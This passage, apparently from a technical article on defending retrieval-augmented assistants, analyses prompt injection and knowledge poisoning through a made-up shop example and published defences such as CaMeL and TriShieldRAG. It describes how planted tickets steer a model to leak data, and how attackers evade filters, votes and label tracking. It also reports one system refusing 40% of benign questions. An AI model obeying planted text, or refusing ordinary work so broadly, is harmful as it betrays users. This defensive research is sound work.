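| 3. Normalise the passages | The visible text stays the same | Odd characters could hide data or instructions from later steps |
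| 4. Scan and tag | The scanner removes the outsider's ticket or misses it | A redactor that is a language model might obey the ticket |
| 5. Redact | Placeholders replace the name and phone number in the old ticket | The model can't leak what it never receives |
| 6. Generate | The model drafts an answer with passage numbers, and perhaps a tool call | |
| 7. Check tool calls | Code blocks any reply on a ticket that isn't the customer's own | A reply is public as soon as the tool runs |
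| 8. Filter the answer | The filter finds no personal data | It may catch what the first redactor missed |
| 9. Check the citations | The policy and delivery record support "nine days left" | The check should cover the final wording |
| 10. Build links and display | The customer receives the answer with its sources | Nothing should reach the browser before the checks finish |

If the scanner misses the outsider's ticket and the model obeys it, the model tries to post customers' contact details in its reply. It has only placeholders to post, so the attack gains nothing at this point. The attack could still work if the placeholders are reversible, as in the design that *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes. If the shop's software restored the originals in every tool call, it would insert the phone number into the reply to the attacker. The limit on who may receive a restored value therefore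 has to cover tool calls as well as answers.

Step 7 goes beyond the defence Ahmed and colleagues tested, whose last layer audits only the answer to the user. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes such uneven coverage as a common mistake, with heavy checks on user questions and light ones on tool outputs and retrieved content.

The order of steps 4 and 5 depends on the software. If the scanner runs on an outside service, scanning first sends that service the personal data. The Polish language-model project *PLLuM* (2025) runs its redactor before its correction and filtering steps, so they never handle the original data. The shop could do the same with a redactor such as Presidio, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it redacts. If the redactor is a general language model, as in SD-RAG, the scan should come first.

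If the redactor runs before the scanner, it may replace a name or address that the scanner would have flagged, but running the scanner first may discard a passage that contains the only evidence for an answer.

A failed check in step 8 or 9 sends the request back to an earlier step. If the model rewrites a sentence to fix its citation, the new sentence may contain a phone number that the filter hasn't checked. PLLuM's system handles this by rerunning its checks after each correction. When it streams an answer, it holds back each sentence until the checks finish and stops at the first violation. A citation check could work the same way, but the reader would already have seen the earlier sentences. If the failed sentence limited refunds to unused goods, the customer would see a refund promise without that limit.

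### Where redaction and citation conflict

The citation check should compare the answer with the text that the model received, not with the original passages. Suppose the redactor removed a town from the old ticket, and the answer names the town anyway. The model must have guessed it or obtained it by another route. A check against the original would confirm the claim, but a check against the redacted copy would reject it.

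Exact quotation fails for the opposite reason. A correct quote from a redacted sentence contains a placeholder that doesn't appear in the original. Even matching software that tolerates small differences, like that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, would reject it. Comparing the quote with the redacted copy solves this, but the shop then has to store that copy for each request, because a language model may redact the same passage differently next time.

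Sanitising causes a similar problem for citations that give character positions. Deleting hidden text shifts everything after it, so a position in the cleaned copy points to the wrong words in the original file.

Redaction can also erase the boundaries between sources. Al Masoud and colleagues describe how SD-RAG joins a document's retrieved passages into one text before redacting them. Its paraphrasing mode then rewrites the whole text, so passage numbers no longer identify anything. An organisation that needs citations would have to redact each passage separately and keep its number attached.

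Consistent placeholders help the model recognise that two passages concern the same person, but they also let a reader combine what each passage reveals. Inconsistent placeholders protect privacy better but make questions across several records harder to answer. Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested language models on 3,427 questions about financial complaints, hospital notes and police reports. The models scored lowest on the police reports, partly, the researchers suggest, because placeholders had removed the words linking each narrative to the other fields in its record. Replacing redacted text with plausible substitutes helped some systems and harmed others, perhaps because the extra detail was also a distraction. An operator would have to test both placeholders and substitutes on its own questions.

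A source list can reveal the personal data that redaction removed. The shop might replace a customer's name throughout a ticket and then cite a file whose title contains it. The citation may also link to the unredacted ticket. According to AWS's documentation, Amazon Bedrock, its service for building AI applications, returns each cited passage's content, metadata and file location without passing them through its guardrails. In the test console, the user can open the raw text or follow a link to the file.

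The shop can avoid this by giving sources neutral labels, such as "support ticket" with a random number, and checking the reader's permissions again when they open the link. A reader without permission should get the redacted copy. They can see that a source exists and roughly what it contains, but can't verify any detail the redactor removed.

### When every guardrail approves a false answer

Suppose the outsider's ticket states that the shop gives refunds within a year. A citation check would approve an answer based on it, as explained earlier. The other guardrails would not flag the ticket, because it contains no instructions or personal data.

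A citation check may reject more correct answers than false ones. The attacker can state the whole false rule in one sentence of the planted passage, while the genuine policy may spread the real rule over several paragraphs, which are harder for the checker to match to an answer.

A register of approved policy documents, like the one He tested, would keep the ticket out of answers about policy. It filters passages by source rather than content, so it also excludes a genuine policy change that nobody has registered. When He left a real amendment off the register to test this, accuracy didn't measurably fall. The filter withheld the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through descriptions in LightRAG's graph for 14 of the 16 questions where He could measure this. Planted text reached the model the same way, because the descriptions didn't record which document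 they came from. The shop would therefore have to apply its register before indexing, to keep outsiders' tickets out of the summaries and graphs that the assistant uses to answer policy questions.

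## TriShieldRAG: three layers that failed together

The outsider's false ticket about refunds is a small case of knowledge poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried this attack on three knowledge bases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per knowledge base, they chose a wrong answer and planted five short documents that supported it. Their attacker could add documents but couldn't see the rest of the knowledge base or try out the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three knowledge bases.

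The planted documents contain false claims but no instructions, so an injection detector won't catch them. Zou and colleagues also tested some simple defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%. Deleting duplicate documents had no effect because a language model had written each planted document separately. A filter for unnatural text failed because the planted documents were as fluent as genuine ones.

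Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur concluded that a single check gives an attacker only one thing to beat, so their defence, *TriShieldRAG*, combines three checks.

### The three layers

The first layer screens each document before it enters the knowledge base. It checks for repetitive wording, patterns typical of planted text, and large differences from the rest of the collection. It blocks any document with a combined score of at least 0.5 out of 1. The third check had no effect in the experiments because the software never calculated the average document needed for comparison.

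The second layer gives each retrieved passage a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source value is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked as untrusted. Consistency measures how many of the passage's words also occur in the other retrieved passages. Relevance is the retriever's score, which has the lowest weight because attackers write their documents to raise it. The layer drops passages that score below 0.35.

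The third layer gives the remaining passages to three models from different companies: Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. If at least two agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and holds a second vote. It accepts the result of that vote even if no two models agree. A single question can therefore take six model calls.

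Each layer examines something different, so the designers hoped that an attack that got past one would fail at another. The 17.3% expected for Ahmed and colleagues' stack rested on a similar assumption that layers fail independently.

### Two attackers

The researchers tested the defence with 100 questions per knowledge base and the documents that Zou and colleagues had published. One attacker used these documents unchanged, while the other knew the design of the defence and changed the documents' formatting but not their false text. The table shows average attack success over three or four trials.

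| Knowledge base | Attacker | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (2.68 million passages) | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Knows the defence | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (5.23 million passages) | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Knows the defence | 86% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the first layer stopped almost all the planted text in the original attack, but only barely. Every planted document scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, and one formatting pattern accounted for the whole score. After the change, scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, and the layer missed all 500 documents. The 1% result is therefore no evidence that the other two layers work, since almost no planted text had reached them.

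The researchers conclude that the stack offers no measurable protection against the second attacker. This slightly understates the first layer's effect, because changing the formatting also weakened the attack on the undefended system, from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions. An attacker who faced no defence would use the original documents and succeed 79% of the time, while one who faced the stack would have to change them and would succeed 62% of the time. By this comparison, the defence lowers the attacker's success rate by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA. Both reductions are much smaller than in the first experiment, where the success rate fell to 1%.

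### Why the later layers didn't compensate

Once the planted documents are in the knowledge base, they score higher on the second layer's consistency measure than genuine passages do. All five support the same claim, so they share more words than passages by different writers. For example, a planted document with a source value of 0.1, a consistency of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.9 gets a trust score of 0.045 + 0.315 + 0.18 = 0.54. A genuine passage from an unknown source, with a consistency of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.6, gets 0.225 + 0.105 + 0.12 = 0.45 and ranks lower.

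The second layer failed even though every planted document in the experiments was marked as coming from an untrusted source. This marking gave the defence a large advantage, because an operator who could label planted documents so reliably would hardly need the other checks.

The vote in the third layer helps only if the models make different mistakes. If three models were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But all three models receive the same passages, so their mistakes may not be independent. To measure the effect, the researchers assembled sets of five passages from Natural Questions, with a chosen number of planted passages in each set. They measured agreement as the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer.

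| Planted passages out of 5 | Attack success | Agreement | Questions on which the retry discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agree when their passages agree, whether or not the passages are true. Agreement was highest when all the passages were false and the models almost always gave the attacker's answer. An operator who looked only at agreement couldn't have told this case from the one with no attack.

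The researchers also write that the defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions because the models disagreed and the retry then discarded the genuine passage for having the lowest trust score. Their table doesn't support this, since the retry never discarded a genuine passage when three or more passages were planted. It did so most often when there was no attack, because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

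The vote may be a better explanation. The undefended system used only one model. In the defended system, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out contradictory evidence on several questions, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

Models from different companies also share mistakes even when nobody has planted anything. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Replacing Llama 3.2 with a stronger model might not make the panel more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. An operator also can't judge a panel by comparing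 its members two at a time, because *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which tested 67 models, found that correlations between pairs understate how often a whole group fails together.

### How many planted passages are too many

The designers assumed that the second and third layers would work as long as planted passages made up less than half of those retrieved. They then measured the share at which planted passages began to score higher for consistency than genuine ones. That share was 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO, a collection of web pages. If the system retrieves five passages, two planted ones are enough to exceed it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and three are enough on MS MARCO.

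The assumption failed because the score counts shared words, not documents, so a few planted passages that repeat the same claim can outweigh a larger number of genuine ones that share little wording. The genuine passages in MS MARCO resemble one another more because they are short web excerpts with a lot of standard text. The researchers' formula put the MS MARCO threshold below 0.214, but they withdrew it after measuring 0.558. Until someone finds a better formula, an operator has to measure the threshold on the organisation's own documents.

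A system below the threshold is still vulnerable. With one planted passage in five (a share of 0.2, just under the threshold for Natural Questions), the attacker already controlled 13% of the answers.

Other detectors also fail as the planted share grows. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested two that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retriever's scores. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the false answer appeared. With five, each caught none of 96, presumably because the planted passages no longer stood out from the others. A single planted passage was enough to reproduce the false answer in all 96 cases, so the other four helped the attacker mainly by removing the evidence that the detectors used.

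### Several citations that agree

Three sources for a claim can share an origin, just as the three models shared their passages, but a reader may still trust the claim more than one with a single source. Suppose the outsider opens three tickets, each mentioning the one-year refund period in different words. If the assistant cites all three to a customer, citation recall and precision are both 100% because each ticket fully supports the claim, even though one person wrote them all.

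Answers often have this weakness without any attack. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic check of the final answer, yet 33.2% cited several pages that went back to the same original source. In news, much of this comes from ordinary reprinting. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 articles closely matched an article from another outlet, usually through a news agency, common ownership or licensing.

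Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote reports containing false claims about invented people, so that the models had no other information about them, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The table shows how often four older models accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
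|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report persuaded the two small models far more often than one did, and the note made no significant difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely when the reports were identical, but when their wording differed, it accepted 36% of the claims despite a similar note. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models give exact repetitions less weight than separate messages. This is sensible, but an attacker can easily get around it by rewording the copies.

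Software that removes near-copies has the same limitation. The detector that Metales and colleagues used matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles rewritten by a language model. A second detector, which checks whether a report adds new names, recognised most of the rewrites. Neither detector deals with sources that tell the same lie without copying one another.

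**Several agreeing citations are therefore stronger evidence only if their sources got the information independently.** A citation check can't establish this from the text, so the application has to record where each passage came from. The TriShieldRAG paper suggests limiting how many passages any one source can contribute, but doesn't test this. The shop could count the accounts that filed the tickets rather than the tickets themselves, which would stop an outsider who uses one account but not one who opens three.

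### What attack success rate leaves out

A defence can stop some attacks and cause other answers to go wrong. To measure both effects, Dahal and Xiong record four answers to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. When passages have been planted,

net reduction = share of false answers prevented − share of false answers introduced

They applied this to an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve any conflicts. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. Counting only the prevented attacks would have made it look as if TrustRAG stopped a third of them.

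This count treated any answer containing the attacker's chosen words as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong then checked the 40 changed answers by hand and found that 16 of the 20 prevented cases were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introduced cases were. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG had therefore prevented 10 more successful attacks than it introduced.

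The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, scoring by word matching gave 46 false answers for TrustRAG and 42 for KeywordAgg, a defence that combines answers from separate passages. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for KeywordAgg. By the same judge's count, telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false claims from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

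The judge also has limits. It agreed with people in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a clear verdict on endorsement, but it gave no clear verdict in another 26. When Dahal and Xiong used it to check TrustRAG's answers to 200 questions per collection without any attack, it gave no clear verdict on whether the answer was correct for 147 questions in one collection and 139 in the other. TrustRAG's low score may come partly from vague answers, which would be a real drawback for users.

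TriShieldRAG reports results for each question, which allows the same comparison. When the attacker knew the defence, the defended system gave the attacker's answer in all four trials on six questions from Natural Questions, while the undefended system never did. For example, the defended system answered Albert Einstein every time when asked who proposed evolution in 1859. The reverse happened on two questions. The rise from 56% to 62% therefore reflects both some attacks that the defence stopped and a larger number of errors that it introduced.

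### From false claims to planted instructions

TriShieldRAG tested only false claims and treats planted instructions as a separate threat. Its first layer would probably fail against instructions too, because a filter that depends on formatting can miss an instruction just as it missed a false claim. The measured thresholds don't apply to instructions, however. A false claim competes with the other passages as evidence, so planting several helps the attacker, but an instruction doesn't need to outweigh anything, and a single email was enough in EchoLeak.

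The second layer could easily let such a passage through. A ticket from an unknown source with a consistency of only 0.2 and a relevance of 0.7 would have a trust score of 0.435, above the minimum of 0.35.

A vote might be more useful against planted instructions than against false claims. Some models resist such instructions much better than others, so the models on a panel may not all follow the same one. But the application would have to hold the vote before it runs any tool call.

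*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared both kinds of attack on newer models, using one planted document per question. The table shows attack success averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The last column shows the result for the most successful of four false-claim attacks on each model.

| Model | Instruction | False claim, PoisonedRAG | False claim, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
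| Mistral-7B | 49% | 67% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 54% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 41% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 37% | 43% | 52% |

A model's resistance to malicious instructions is a poor guide to its resistance to false claims. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to instructions, while the other three models were more vulnerable to false claims. The instructions only tried to change the answer to a question, so the figures don't measure how often a model would send data or misuse a tool. The figures also rely on word matching, which may count answers as successful attacks when they mention the false claim only to reject it.

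One defence that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, AstuteRAG, has the model compare the retrieved passages with its own knowledge. On GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of instructions from 94% to 8% and that of PoisonedRAG's false claims from 54% to 9%. On DeepSeek-V4-flash, the rates fell only from 37% to 32% and from 43% to 42%.

Even the result for GPT-5.2 may not hold in the shop. The test questions were about public facts, which the model could have learned in training, but it doesn't know the shop's refund policy. It might still recognise that a ticket contains an instruction. But if the ticket only says that refunds last a year, the model can only compare that claim with the other passages.

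## Keeping retrieved text away from the model that acts

Most of the guardrails described so far depend on recognising something, such as an instruction, a phone number or an unsupported claim, and they fail when it takes a form the developer didn't expect. An operator can instead design the system so that a planted instruction can't control any tools. A model without tools processes the outsider's ticket, and the model that chooses the tools never receives it. SD-RAG also separates two model calls, but only to keep the user's question away from unredacted text.

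### A planner and a reader

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recalls proposing in April 2023 to split the work between two models. A privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't call tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as "email summary 1". The planner can refer to that name, for example to have the summary displayed, but never receives the summary.

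An instruction in an email can then distort the summary, but it can't make the planner call a tool. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a remaining gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner's steps then run as intended but send the document to the attacker. The split protects the order of the steps, known as control flow, but not the values that pass between them, known as data flow.

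### CaMeL: a program written from the request alone

The DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes a system called CaMeL that closes this gap. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For Bob's document, the policy could allow sending only to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any other.

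In the imaginary shop, a logged-in customer might ask the assistant to work out whether she can still return her kettle, and to post the answer on her ticket. The planner could write this program:

1. Fetch the customer's delivery record.
2. Search the document store for passages about refunds.
3. Have the quarantined model answer the question from the results of steps 1 and 2.
4. Post that answer on the customer's own ticket.

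The planner finishes the program before the search runs, so the instruction planted in the outsider's ticket can't add a fifth step. When the search returns that ticket, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model in step 3. It can't change where step 4 posts, because the ticket number comes from the customer's login.

The instruction could still make the quarantined model include another customer's phone number in the answer. However, the old ticket that contains the number has a label restricting it to its owner and the staff. The answer inherits this restriction because it depends on the ticket, so the policy blocks step 4. The interpreter doesn't need to recognise a phone number, so the same check would also protect a takeover plan or a password.

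The policy would also block an honest answer, because the labels record every passage supplied to the model for that answer, whether or not the model used it. The program could avoid this by leaving other customers' tickets out of the search, but the planner or the developer has to build in that restriction beforehand.

### Security and tasks completed

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software, with 629 test cases that contain a planted instruction. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original tests. Other researchers who reran CaMeL also found that it stopped almost every attack, but in their tests it completed far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no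 attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that it completed 40.4% of tasks, compared with 28.3% and 87.0% for an undefended agent.

Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with the policies on. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a second model showed a similar drop.

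The policies stopped few additional attacks in this test. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the program for the task would never contain, so planning first was enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the program contained suitable calls, but only 3 of 282 attacks on the two models succeeded with the policies off, and none succeeded with them on.

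Attackers who study the programs might do better. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which the attacker makes the quarantined model return data that sends a legitimate program down the path the attacker wants. If the shop's program issued a refund whenever the quarantined model answered "yes", the outsider's ticket would only need to make the model answer "yes" instead of "no".

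A planner can also undo the separation by itself. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's text to choose among them. This gave control back to whoever wrote the file, and one attack succeeded on each model.

### AgentSys: planning one step at a time

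CaMeL's planner must plan every step in advance, which suits a refund request better than an investigation in which each finding determines the next search. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives up part of the separation to make such investigations possible. Its main agent plans one step at a time. Before each tool call, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker model, which receives neither the user's request nor the conversation, extracts those fields from the tool's output. The system returns only those fields to the main agent and discards everything else the worker processed.

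Discarding the rest matters because an ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its context, so a planted instruction can take effect at any later step. On undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks that began in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for those that began in the second.

Workers may call further tools. If a call could change something, for example by sending a message, another model checks it against the user's request without receiving any retrieved text. If that model rejects the call, the system strips the tool's output of anything that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed limit.

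The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The last row shows results without the check on workers' tool calls or the removal of instructions.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 3.25 million |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 2.2% | 56.1% | Not reported |

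Isolation provided most of the protection. When Wen and colleagues removed it and kept the other two measures, the attack success rate rose to 8.6%. The comparison probably puts CaMeL at a disadvantage, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

AgentSys also offers a weaker guarantee. The software checks that the worker's reply is valid JSON, a standard data format, but not that it matches the declared fields. A text field can also hold an instruction. The main agent can therefore still receive text that an attacker wrote. When Wen and colleagues used an automated attack that revised its wording after each failure, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 2.1% overall, and from 2.8% to 6.9% on the banking tasks.

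### Cordon-MAS: claims instead of documents

CaMeL and AgentSys mainly protect tool calls, but a false answer can do harm even when no tool is called. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. An extractor turns the documents into claim cards, each containing one factual statement and its source. An auditor compares the cards and rejects suspicious ones. A gate checks whether the remaining cards are sufficient and consistent, and a writer produces the answer from those cards alone.

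The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. Support is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65.

This formula works against a lone false document among several true ones, but the shop has only one refund policy. Suppose the policy says 30 days, the outsider's ticket says a year, and each claim has an influence of 0.9. Neither claim has any support, so both have a risk of 0.9 and the assistant refuses to answer. If the outsider opens three tickets that agree, two of the three other claims support each false claim, and its risk falls to 0.3. The true claim's risk is still 0.9, so the auditor rejects the shop's own policy and accepts the false one.

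Yu and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions from each of five public collections, with one planted document per question. The attack succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% without a defence. Telling an ordinary model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text helped much less, because the model sometimes noticed a contradiction and repeated the false claim anyway. On two of the collections, this instruction lowered attack success only from 34% to 24%.

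The result with one planted document may not be stable. On one collection, attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded 2.0% of the time in the main sample but 26.5% in another sample of 100 questions. When attackers planted several documents that supported one another, false claims got through the whole system 63% of the time.

Cordon-MAS also refused 40% of questions when nobody had planted anything. Yu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that "refused queries are never wrong". Their figures for three collections, averaged here, give this argument some weight:

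| System, without an attack | Correct | Wrong or incomplete | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Cordon-MAS | 56% | 12% | 32% |

The system lost few correct answers and avoided many bad ones. Someone checking a drug dose would probably accept that trade-off, but the kettle buyer might not, especially since each question costs 2.8 times as much and takes 2.2 times as long to answer.

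### RobustRAG: a provable limit on bad passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. A bad passage can therefore corrupt only its own answer, unlike in TriShieldRAG's vote. The *TriShieldRAG* paper concludes that isolating passages makes votes independent, but using models from different companies does not.

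For multiple-choice questions, the guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker controls at most *b* of them. The attacker can't change the answers from the other *k* − *b* passages. If the leading option has *w* votes among those and the runner-up has *r*, the attacker can raise the runner-up to at most *r* + *b*. The result is therefore safe whenever

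*w* − *r* > *b*

If an attacker controls one of ten passages, they can't overturn a six-to-three vote among the other nine, but a five-to-four vote has no guarantee because they could force a tie.

Free-text answers can't be counted as votes directly, because "30 days" and "a period of thirty days" wouldn't match. One version of RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. If a keyword must appear in two answers to be kept and one passage is bad, the method always keeps a word that appears in two good answers and never keeps one that only the attacker uses. The attacker can affect only whether it keeps words that appear in exactly one good answer. Xiang and colleagues try every combination of those words and certify the question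 if the final answer is correct each time.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The number of malicious passages among those retrieved stays within the assumed limit.
- Passages with useful, true information outnumber the malicious ones.
- The model always chooses the most probable next token, so that the same input gives the same output.

Using the small model Mistral-7B, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee that RobustRAG would answer 38% of the short-answer questions in one collection correctly, whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, about the same as for the undefended system (69%). With five bad passages, they could not guarantee any answers. In their tests with one bad passage, actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

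The certificate also requires a known correct answer and a clean set of passages. An operator can use it to estimate what share of questions is safe, but not to certify a live answer to a customer.

The shop would rarely meet the conditions. Only one document states the refund period, so a single false ticket would leave the sources evenly split. The answer "nine days left" also requires two passages, the policy and the delivery record, whereas Xiang and colleagues tested questions that one passage can answer. RobustRAG and Cordon-MAS rely on several documents stating the same fact. This is common for public facts on the web but unusual for a company's internal rules, where a register of approved documents would help more.

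### Help for citations and redaction

With claim cards, the writer can cite a card's number, and code can build the link as described for EchoLeak. The writer never receives the planted document, which makes it harder for an attacker to suppress the source. The software should take the document's identity from the retrieval log, since the extractor processes the attacker's text and could misidentify the document. A support check must compare the answer with the original passage, because a card contains only the extractor's version of the claim.

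Labels can keep private values out of outgoing calls even when redaction misses them. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead searches the arguments of each tool call for sensitive patterns and redacts any matches. This method needs no record of where a value came from, but it has the same weaknesses as other pattern matching.

The split also offers some privacy from the companies that run the models. Willison points out that CaMeL's planner receives only the user's request. An operator could therefore use a powerful commercial model as the planner and run a smaller quarantined model locally, so that private documents never leave the operator's own systems.

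### Where labels fail

Labels protect data only as far as the software tracks them. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance exceeds a certain amount. If the variable is unchanged, anyone who can read it can infer that the balance doesn't exceed that amount. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret in that case. They built their own system, with computer-checked proofs that labels follow every value, provided the developer labels the sources correctly.

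Labels can also disappear when one agent sends a request to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies set. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The summary still contained an instruction from the applicant database, so the messaging agent also emailed the data to an outsider.

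The proposed remedy sends the request and the untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Using CaMeL in each agent left only a small gap in this benchmark, but the applicant case shows that an attacker can exploit it.

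False statements remain a problem even when every label is correct. CaMeL's quarantined model could take the one-year refund period from the outsider's ticket, and the program would post it without breaking any rule about private data. The label records that the claim came from a ticket, so a policy could refuse tickets as evidence of the shop's rules, but someone would have to write that policy.

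The answer can also mislead the user directly, as the phishing message did at Bunq. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect what it displays, so a summary could repeat a planted request to forward a file, and the user might forward it. They suggest scanning answers for such requests, which brings back a filter that attackers can try to evade.

### The price, and the defenders' replies

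The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who must approve too many actions stop paying attention. Willison calls the design promising but is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose matching the controls to the risk: a basic check for looking something up, a confirmation for changing the user's own files, and strict approval for payments or emails.

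Lost functionality is harder to recover. Zhao and colleagues argue that CaMeL doesn't suit agents that choose their tools as they work. Their alternative, ClawGuard, derives access rules from the user's request, asks the user to confirm them, and checks every tool call against them. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks, but the five models tested already resisted at least 92.8% of those attacks without it.

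Some defenders deliberately limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" and consider this a valuable trade-off. A shop assistant that handles a few kinds of request would lose little, but a general office assistant like Copilot would lose much of its appeal.

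Others expect better models to reduce the loss of function. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that the agent kept up to 57% of its original performance when given five attempts at each task. The system's designers expect stronger planners to improve performance without weakening security.

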